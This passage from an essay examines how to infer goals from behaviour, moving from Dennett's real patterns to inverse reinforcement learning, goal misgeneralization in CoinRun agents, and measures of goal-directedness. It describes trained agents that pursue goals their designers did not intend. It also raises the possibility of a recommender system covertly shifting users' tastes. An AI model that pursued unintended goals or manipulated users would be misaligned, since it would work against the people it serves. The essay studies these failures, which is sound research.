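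Dennett calls the saving a compression, but unlike the saving in the dot frames, it is a saving of computation. Conway's rule and the starting cells fix everything that follows, so a complete record of a million ticks takes hardly more bits than a record of the first tick. To find the next chess move by applying the rule, an observer would have to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, but she can find it in her head by thinking about chess. The intentional stance is useful largely because it gives an answer in time to act on it, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

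In *Patterns All The Way Up*, the philosopher of science James Ladyman accepts real patterns but thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model for them, because Life has a single lowest level from which an observer can recover everything else exactly. Patterns in science usually discard information permanently. The gas laws describe a gas with three quantities in place of some 10²³, and nobody can work back from its pressure to the positions of its molecules. The laws also hold only approximately and on the right scale. Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume, requires the volume to change slowly, and it doesn't apply to a few particles in a vast empty space. Predictions about people resemble the gas laws in these respects. An observer can predict that Mrs Gardner's husband will arrive with a bottle of wine, but can infer very little from that about where his feet will be.

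Nobody has applied the compression test to human behaviour as one can apply it to dots. There is no agreed bit map of a person's day, and nobody has measured the length of a description of that day in terms of beliefs and desires. Dennett relied on the success of everyday predictions to argue that such a description would plausibly be much shorter than the bit map.

### Are beliefs as real as centres of gravity?

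Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. One critic replied that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett asked which abstract points are worth using, and set aside whether such points exist. His "lost sock centre", the middle of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help to describe real forces, and we should take beliefs seriously too if they help to describe real patterns in what people do.

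Dennett's position falls in the middle of a dispute among philosophers who mostly agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains sentence-like structures that correspond to them, so that the pattern seen dimly in behaviour exists in purer form inside the head. Donald Davidson, like Dennett, looked for the pattern in behaviour, but he thought that two good accounts of someone's beliefs differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, whereas Dennett thought they could really conflict. Dennett took Richard Rorty to hold that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation, and replied that belief talk would then be no better than astrology, whose followers also see patterns but have never got rich by betting on them. Paul Churchland admired the predictive power of belief talk but expected neuroscience to replace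 it with something better. Dennett granted that a complete account of the brain would predict much of what now looks like noise, but he doubted that anyone would be willing to do the calculations.

Dennett printed a second set of frames to argue against Fodor. He scattered black dots around five centres, densely near each centre and sparsely further out, so there were no edges. Then he had a program repeatedly pick a vertical strip of three dots at random and turn the whole strip the colour of its majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, much like bar code, although nothing in the program specifies a bar or an edge. Orderly talk about beliefs could likewise describe a brain that contains nothing so orderly. Dennett suspected that words make our beliefs look more definite than they are, because a speaker has to choose one word or another.

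A careful observer can tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second program often puts an edge at the ninth or eleventh dot, while the first almost always puts it at the tenth. Dennett held that it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. He is surely right about describing an existing frame. Predicting the next frame requires more care, because two processes that produce similar results now may stop doing so when conditions change.

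### From old data to new

A forecaster who has found a short description of everything a system has done so far may worry that the pattern is a fluke, but chance rarely produces a frame that can be compressed much. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹⁻ᵏ descriptions at least *k* bits shorter than the bit map, and each describes only one frame. So fewer than one frame in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can have such a description. For a saving of twenty bits, this is fewer than one in 500,000. If she chose her way of describing frames before looking at any, even a saving of twenty bits is very unlikely to be luck, and the description of frame B saves more than four hundred.

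She may also worry that the system will change, which compression can't rule out. If the printer runs out of black ink at the bottom of the frame, the 900 dots above compress as well as before.

Minimum description length is a standard statistical method for choosing between patterns. It adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections the rule needs, and the best rule has the smallest total. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) illustrates the method with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each correction and nothing for the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits for the rule but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits. The second rule is the best of these three,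 although repeating 01101110 twice would take only 8 bits and make no mistakes. A forecaster has good reason to count the length of the rule as well as the errors, because a rule that fits every accident in the old data will usually predict the same accidents again.

Gładziejewski connects this method with Bayesian inference, and the connection brings out what it takes for granted. An efficient code describes something of probability *P* in −log₂ *P* bits. The rule with the smallest total length is then the one with the largest value of

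P(rule) × P(data, given the rule),

and by Bayes' theorem that is the most probable rule given the data. But the first factor, the probability of the rule before anyone looked at the data, comes from the forecaster's choice of language. She has assumed that each extra bit in a rule makes it half as likely. If this assumption suits the process she is trying to predict, the shortest description is a good guide to the future. The old data alone cannot tell her whether it does.

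Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), built prediction into their definition of a real pattern. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes the definition and explains its parts. The pattern must be projectible, which means that it also holds in data beyond those in which it was found. It must allow a more economical encoding than the bit map, and there must be no simpler real pattern that makes the same predictions possible. Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce the data from a compact description. This suits the Game of Life better than counting bits does. They wanted to avoid two results that Dennett had accepted, an enormous number of real patterns and a standard of reality that depends on how much noise the observer tolerates.

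James McAllister, a philosopher of science at Leiden, thinks no such definition can work. Any series of measurements can be split into any pattern you choose and a remainder, and often many of these patterns are worth studying. For example, the sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's gravity is uneven, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

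McAllister holds that projectibility concerns only how much noise comes with a pattern. If a pattern fits one data set with 10% noise and the next with 40%, we learn that we underestimated the noise, and he sees no reason to conclude that the pattern was never real. He also argues that compression can favour the wrong pattern. If one pattern in the data has a genuine cause and another has none, an experimenter can choose the other causes at work so that the uncaused pattern compresses the data better. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of something in the world.

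This view is hard to accept in full. A sea height of 5 centimetres is the sum of 100 and −95, but that does not mean anything raised the sea by 100 centimetres. In the rigged experiment, the second pattern now has a cause, because the experimenter put it there, and anyone who bets on it will win for as long as the arrangement lasts. But a forecaster can defer to McAllister on which patterns are real and still care about which are projectible. If Jones sets his odds for 33% errors and the noise rises to 50%, he will lose money even if his pattern is real.

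A forecaster can also define a pattern by its predictions. Reviewing Dennett's *Brainchildren* in The Bactra Review, the statistician Cosma Shalizi noted that Dennett considers a single series of data, and that the problem is different if the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a whole family of series. A coin is a good model of coin tossing, even though no short description will give the results of a thousand tosses. Shalizi pointed to a technique of the physicist James Crutchfield for building the smallest model that predicts as well as the signal allows. It treats two histories as the same whenever they give the same odds for what comes next, so the forecaster keeps only the facts about the past that affect her predictions. She still has to assume that the odds stay the same.

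Evidence of different kinds can support that assumption. Ladyman now emphasizes that real objects show up in more than one kind of measurement. Some physicists doubted that atoms existed until several quite different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of a substance. A goal can pass a similar test. If someone's spending, conversation and route to work all suggest that she wants to move to the coast, the attribution is less likely to rest on a quirk of one set of data.

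In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science at the University of Arizona, argued that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's reading of simple high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour. He has since proposed a stricter test, described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as following a pattern. The system really has the pattern if a short program can accurately translate its states into the states that the model describes. The test is meant to restrain people's readiness to read patterns into things, which Millhouse illustrates with a team of researchers who scanned the brain of a dead salmon and got results that looked like brain activity. With a long enough dictionary, someone could translate the jostling of molecules in a stone into the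 moves of a chess game, but the stone would fail the test because the dictionary would have to contain the whole game.

Dennett never published a response to this recent work. According to Millhouse, who co-edited a 2026 volume on Dennett's paper, Dennett had planned to respond to every chapter but died before he could (University of Arizona, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026).

### A machine that looks everything up

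In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives sensible answers without working any of them out. It holds typed conversations that last at most an hour. Its programmers list everything a person could type first and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the person could type next, and continue until they have covered the whole hour of conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent, since all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

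By treating the machine as a rational agent, someone who read the transcripts could predict its replies about as well as a person's. The transcripts would also compress about as well. But when the hour is over, the machine has no reply to print, and a reader couldn't have predicted this from the transcripts. Millhouse's test does distinguish the machine from a person, because the only thing that changes inside the machine is its place in the table. An interpreter who described it as weighing possible replies would have to supply all the weighing herself.

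Dennett answered that nobody could build Block's machine because of combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of cases as choices multiply. If the person has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each of twenty turns, the machine's table of replies needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries for the last turn alone, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block knew this, but his claim was about what intelligence is, which required only a machine that could exist in principle. A forecaster deals with machines that people have actually built, so Dennett's argument is the stronger one for her purposes.

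She can turn his answer into a test. Suppose the machine relies on a table that covers a share *f* of the situations in some range, and fails in all the others. If an examiner picks *n* situations from the range at random, the machine passes all of them with probability *f*ⁿ. With 97% coverage, it has only about a 5% chance of passing a hundred tests. A machine that does pass them probably handles nearly the whole range. If the range contains 10⁶⁰ situations, the machine can't be relying on a table, so it must have some way of producing good answers in cases that nobody prepared.

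This reasoning applies only to the range the examiner picked from, and some ranges are small enough to store in a table. Chess programmers have stored the outcome of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces on the board. A program that only consulted these tables would play every such ending perfectly but would have no entry for a position with eight pieces. An observer could watch it win a thousand endings without discovering this limit, but she would find it by setting up one position with eight pieces or by reading the program.

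## Different goals that fit the same behaviour

A machine that passes a hundred varied tests can probably pass others from the same range, but its success doesn't show what it is trying to achieve. Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation so far and to different behaviour in the next one. Dennett accepted that this happens with people too, and gave the example of a woman called Ella.

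### Two readings of Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Jones and Brown, the two men who bet on dots, also interpret Ella's behaviour. Each attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to her, down to details such as wanting to talk about football on Mondays. Their accounts agree in outline but differ on some points because each man simplifies her differently. They often make the same bet on what she will do next. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and neither can find a pattern in his losses that would help him improve his account.

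Brown then predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett held that her suicide would not necessarily show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones could attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought both accounts could be reliable over the long run, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

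Dennett thought that some interpretations fail. One fails if its defender has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent a fantasy to explain the mistake. He also granted that in the last seconds before the act the evidence would shift in Brown's favour. With enough detail, someone could perhaps have predicted the act earlier, but only by leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

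Even if there is no fact about what Ella really believed, there will be a fact about whether she kills herself, and that is what matters to anyone who could help her. The two men's records give little guidance. Suppose each has made 1,000 predictions and got 900 right. One more mistake changes his error rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, while luck alone would typically move it by about one point. Track records are generally of little help with rare and grave outcomes. An accountant's twenty years of honest work reveal little about what he would do if he could steal a fortune without anyone noticing, because an honest man and a cautious thief would have spent those years much the same way.

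Dennett is right that a single miss doesn't refute Jones's account. But Jones's allowance for noise gives a wrong guess about dinner the same weight as a wrong guess about suicide, and nobody who cared about Ella would weigh them equally. If some errors are this much worse than others, a forecaster may have good reason to prefer Brown's account even if it does slightly worse on everything else.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

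AI researchers met a similar problem when they tried to make computers learn what people want by watching them. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because all behaviour then earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

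Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences. More observation can remove other ambiguities. If the nearest shop is also the cheapest, a shopper who always goes there may care about distance or about price, and an observer can find out which when a cheaper shop opens further away. But this inference assumes that the shopper acts sensibly on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption.

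They describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward, *R*. The other is a planner, *p*, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy that results, π = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns one into the other, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Suppose a man who is offered tea or coffee takes the tea:

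| What he wants | How he chooses | What he takes | What he would take if he chose well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | He picks what he wants most | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee | He picks what he wants least | Tea | Coffee |
| Neither more than the other | He follows a fixed rule: take tea | Tea | Either |

All three accounts explain the choice, and an observer can extend each to everything else the man does. The coffee account is the tea account with the sign of every reward reversed and a planner that picks the worst option instead of the best. These two reversals cancel out in every situation, so no new drink or experiment will distinguish the tea and coffee accounts.

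Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, the tea account is not much simpler than the other two, though most people would call it simpler and therefore more likely. The coffee account is about as short because its two minus signs take very few bits. The fixed rule has to cover every situation the man might face, but its program can still be short, because it can work out what a tea lover would do and use the answer as the rule. The same method works for any planner and reward, so no account of the man can be much shorter than the absurd ones.

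Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a sensible account would be considerably longer than these, because it has to specify which of the man's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to give the size of the effect in each case. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The part about minus signs and fixed rules has a proof, but it assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest.

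The test that separated bar code from noise therefore can't determine what someone wants. This is less of a problem for prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew the man's whole policy, and all three accounts predict the same behaviour. The differences matter to someone who wants to help him, or to predict what he would do if he became better at getting what he wants. Whatever a helper does, there is a reward compatible with the man's behaviour under which doing it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

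Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. The assumption that people have Dennett's basic desires can serve as one. An observer who assumes that people want food and mostly pursue it sensibly can reject the reversed account of a man who eats regularly.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

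Whether it matters that several rewards fit depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put this as a condition. Let *f*(*R*) be the evidence that a reward *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) the answer that someone needs. The evidence is sufficient if, for all rewards,

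*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

Someone who wants to copy a good driver on the same roads doesn't need to know why the driver prefers certain routes, as long as those routes are best under every reward that fits the driver's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the kinds of evidence they studied are enough to find the best policy when the environment stays the same.

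One harmless change adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′, where Φ assigns a number to each situation and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. After discounting, the amount added on entering a situation cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the best course of action stays the same.

Ambiguity about an agent's rewards that is harmless in one environment can cause errors in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B half the time. An observer who learns only the action's average value can't tell whether A and B are worth 1 each or A is worth 11 and B is worth −9. Both rewards average 1, so they support the same decisions. But if B becomes certain, the action is worth 1 on the first reward and −9 on the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's odds change, a reward that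 fitted perfectly under the old odds can give that action any value under the new ones. The proof applies when rewards depend on both the action and its result.

A person's mistakes can reduce the ambiguity about their goals. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which one is better but not by how much. In a common model, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If a person picks the better option with frequency *q*, the difference in value is proportional to ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). So if someone picks the better option 73% of the time in one comparison and 88% in another, the difference in value is about twice as large in the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies on unlimited data and on people making exactly the kind of mistakes described by the model.

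### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

A forecaster might hope that rationality alone would limit the goals she has to consider. Decision theorists have shown that an agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer avoidable losses. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Some people inferred from these coherence arguments that advanced AI would pursue goals.

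Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that such a function is easy to construct by ranking the history of what the system did above all other histories. Even Dennett's lectern maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it stays where it is and 0 to the rest.

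Suppose a robot will make twenty turns, each to the left or the right. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and for each there is a utility function that ranks it first. After the robot has made ten turns, 1,024 of these functions still fit its behaviour. Half of them favour a left turn next and half a right turn, so an observer who considers them all equally likely has learned nothing about the eleventh turn.

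A forecaster can predict where a robot will go if she considers only goals of reaching some place in the building. If the robot has gone to the charging point from three different rooms, she can expect it to go there from a fourth, because she has excluded goals such as going to the charging point from those three rooms and to the window from the fourth. Attributing a goal therefore allows a prediction only if the forecaster restricts the possible goals beforehand. This is why maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well goals predict behaviour, needs a stated goal or set of goals.

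*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues directly against his conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Even if advanced AI systems are under pressure to pursue some goal consistently, a forecaster still has to find out which one.

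### The agent that ran past the coin

Inferring a system's goal from what its makers trained it to do can give the wrong answer, as an experiment with a simple video game showed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

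The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. An observer could have predicted the agent's behaviour in training equally well by supposing that it wanted the coin or that it wanted to go right. Knowing that only the coin earned a reward would have favoured the coin explanation, which was wrong.

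Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a crude program that only moved right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The agent's apparent partial success came mostly from coins that happened to be in its way. In one level, it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

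When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, even though, on the 2023 figures, ignoring the coin in those levels would have lost it less than 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught an agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze, where an agent that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

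In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not distinguished between colour and shape as the goal. They also trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

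Armstrong and colleagues used their own program to generate two candidate rewards for CoinRun, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This rose to 71.70% when a person looked at two pictures and chose the correct candidate, which supplied one bit of information. The method is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so these results need independent confirmation.

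*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that total rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the intended goal and a wrong one require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce it. If the two goals require different behaviour in 90% of levels after training, and an agent pursuing the wrong one can lose more than 0.5 in each of those levels, it can lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability. When coins were placed at random in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent mostly learned the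 intended goal.

They also studied a remedy based on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score in a level. A second program keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignored the coin would soon face many levels where the coin isn't where the agent goes. If training brings the agent within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, it will fall at most 0.01 short of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, existing versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed.

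The guarantee holds only if designers can create situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and reward the right behaviour there. This is hardest for rare and grave situations, which designers may be unable to create or may never have imagined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to argue that an AI can learn the wrong goal even if its designers specify the right one perfectly. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it used small networks in a simple game. We therefore can't infer from it how often this happens in larger systems such as today's language-model agents, whose behaviour also fits more than one goal.

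### Ruling out rival goals

Dennett accepted in *True Believers* that a simple thermostat's behaviour fits many readings, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. But suppose engineers give it a camera that can detect people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition connects it to more of the world and leaves fewer other jobs it could do. Eventually, Dennett argued, only one reading is left in practice, though never in principle.

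He credited McCarthy with a comparison to secret messages. The longer a message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it both make sense. In a simple cipher, where each letter of the alphabet stands for another, there are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys, so identifying one takes about 88 bits. Because ordinary English is predictable, each letter of the message supplies about 3.2 of those bits, so 28 letters are usually enough.

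The comparison works only if the decoder knows that the message is in English. If any string of letters could be a message, every key would remain possible, just as every utility function does in Shah's argument. A longer message also doesn't help the decoder work out a letter that never appears in it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent never saw a coin away from the right-hand end in training, so 100,000 levels left an observer with the same two readings of the agent as the first few had.

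Ella's case is compatible with Dennett's 1981 claim that radically different interpretations of human beings are practically negligible, because Brown and Jones don't interpret her in radically different ways. They agree about most of what she believes and wants. What they know about her rules out thousands of wild interpretations but leaves two similar ones that differ over the decision that matters most.

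Experiments can distinguish between goals that fit the same observed behaviour. After Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin, they still didn't know whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. So they built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, fitted a different goal. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and were much the same with or without a coin there. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

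The wall test relies on the assumption that the agent pursues its goal competently. It could not rule out an agent that wants to go left but always does the opposite of what it wants. A forecaster can usually ignore that possibility, because it leads to the same predictions. With people, the larger obstacle is that many revealing experiments would be cruel or impossible. But a friend worried about Ella can ask her how she is, and will probably learn more from her answer than from observing her dinner orders for another month.

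If several goals still fit, a forecaster doesn't have to choose one. The goals may agree about the outcome, as the two readings of the CoinRun agent did whenever the coin was at the end. If they disagree, she can weight each goal by how probable she thinks it is:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome given that goal).

Suppose Ella has a 20% chance of killing herself on Brown's account and a 0.1% chance on Jones's. A forecaster who trusts the two accounts equally should put the chance at about 10%. A forecaster who thinks there is only one chance in ten that Brown is right should still put it at about 2%, roughly twenty times Jones's figure. Both forecasters also need to leave some probability for accounts they haven't thought of, which this calculation omits.

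## Measuring how much a goal adds to prediction

A forecaster who weighs rival goals has already assumed that the system pursues one of them. But attributing a goal may not improve her predictions, because a simple mechanical rule or even a blind guess might predict just as well. Dennett left this comparison to judgement. Researchers have since calculated how much a goal adds to prediction, and the results depend heavily on which alternative they compare it with.

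### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system. Describing it as a device means predicting it from a rule that gives the odds of its next action based on what it has met so far, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Describing it as an agent means predicting it from a goal. Both descriptions can fit the same system. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also only reacts to its input, but "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a rule for the network, which would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

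The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible devices, give each a starting probability, and work out how probable the observed behaviour is on average across the list. Call this *D*.
2. Do the same with a list of possible goals. Call this *A*.
3. Treat the two kinds of description as equally likely at the start and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves one square at a time through a small maze with four coloured balloons in it. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are four possible moves and six kinds of square, which gives 24 situations. A fixed rule assigns a move to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. An agent wants one of the balloons. It takes a best move towards the balloon with some fixed probability and a wrong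 move otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of that probability, so it allows for clumsy agents.

The table gives the surprise of each path, −ln P, under both descriptions. The description with the lower surprise predicts the path better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7, and a difference of 6.9 by about 1,000.

| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
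|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results match what a person would say. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon wasted 30 of them, but the odds still favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the balloon was hard to reach.

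The result for the triangle that switched goals depends on which agents are on the list. Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally switch goals. When they allowed only agents that keep one goal throughout, the surprise rose from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device description scored better. They think the simple rule explains the wall-following triangle better than a desire to avoid the walls does, though they admit the second reading is tempting. They may be right, but the calculation did not test this, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

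The random path shows a different weakness. The calculation gives a 92% probability that this triangle is a device, but this means only that the device description predicts the path better than the other description does. Both do worse than a forecaster who gives each of the four moves equal probability, whose surprise would be 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

A forecaster could do without short lists and consider every device and every goal that a computer program can express, halving the starting probability for each extra bit of description. But she can rewrite any agent as a device that works out the best move and makes it. This adds a fixed number of bits however long the behaviour goes on, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed that number. As in the Game of Life, counting bits leaves out the calculation that the intentional stance saves, so Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising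 devices for computing time as well. But then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent description's planning is not penalised, so they also propose penalising agents by counting the length of each goal twice. The behaviour does not determine how large this second penalty should be. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

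### The mouse that usually finds the cheese

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, compares a goal with chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduced it with a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The score takes four steps to compute:

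1. State the goal as a utility function. Here the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For every level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. Measure how well each of these policies predicts the real mouse, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Keep the best.
4. Subtract the same measure for a forecaster who guesses evenly between left and right.

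The second step needs some explanation. A forecaster who knows only an agent's goal and how often it succeeds should not assume anything else about it, such as a fondness for turning left. The most random policy is the one that adds no such assumption. For a single choice, it gives each action *d* a probability proportional to

e^(β*U*(*d*)),

where *U*(*d*) is the average utility of the action and β is a number that stands for how rational the agent is. If β is 0, the agent acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a β of ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is ½, and 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

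This policy predicts the mouse best, and its average is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Assigning probability ½ to each action gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that goes left or right at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy serves the goal rather than being random. The evidence adds up over repeated choices. After twenty choices, it typically gives odds against pure chance of about 47 to 1 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, and about a million to 1 (2²⁰) for the perfect mouse.

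Written out for any number of decisions, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(*D* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))].

Here π′ ranges over the most random policies from the second step, *D* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the decisions, and the average E is over the system's actual behavior. In a task with many decisions, a program finds the best π′ by adjusting β until the model achieves the same average utility as the system.

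Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, as it should. A goal that the system cannot affect scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because neither result looks like an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can attach a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance, which a forecaster must do to tell the two mice apart.

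Often nobody knows what the goal might be. For example, someone may suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its users' tastes, without knowing in which direction. The measure is then the highest score that any utility function over the users' tastes achieves. In the mouse example, only three utility functions are worth trying: one that favours the cheese, one that favours its absence and one that is indifferent.

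MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of purpose without waiting a week, but she can't use the score to tell whether the agent pursues a goal for its own sake or only as a means to another.

### Scores on the edge of a cliff

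The experiments took place in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. It receives 10 in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. Wind also pushes it up one square 30% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues made an otherwise good agent act at random some of the time. It scored 2.4 for the real reward when 10% of its actions were random, 0.20 at 50%, and almost nothing at 90%. They also used a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the agent, and the score for that reward fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09 at the same three levels.

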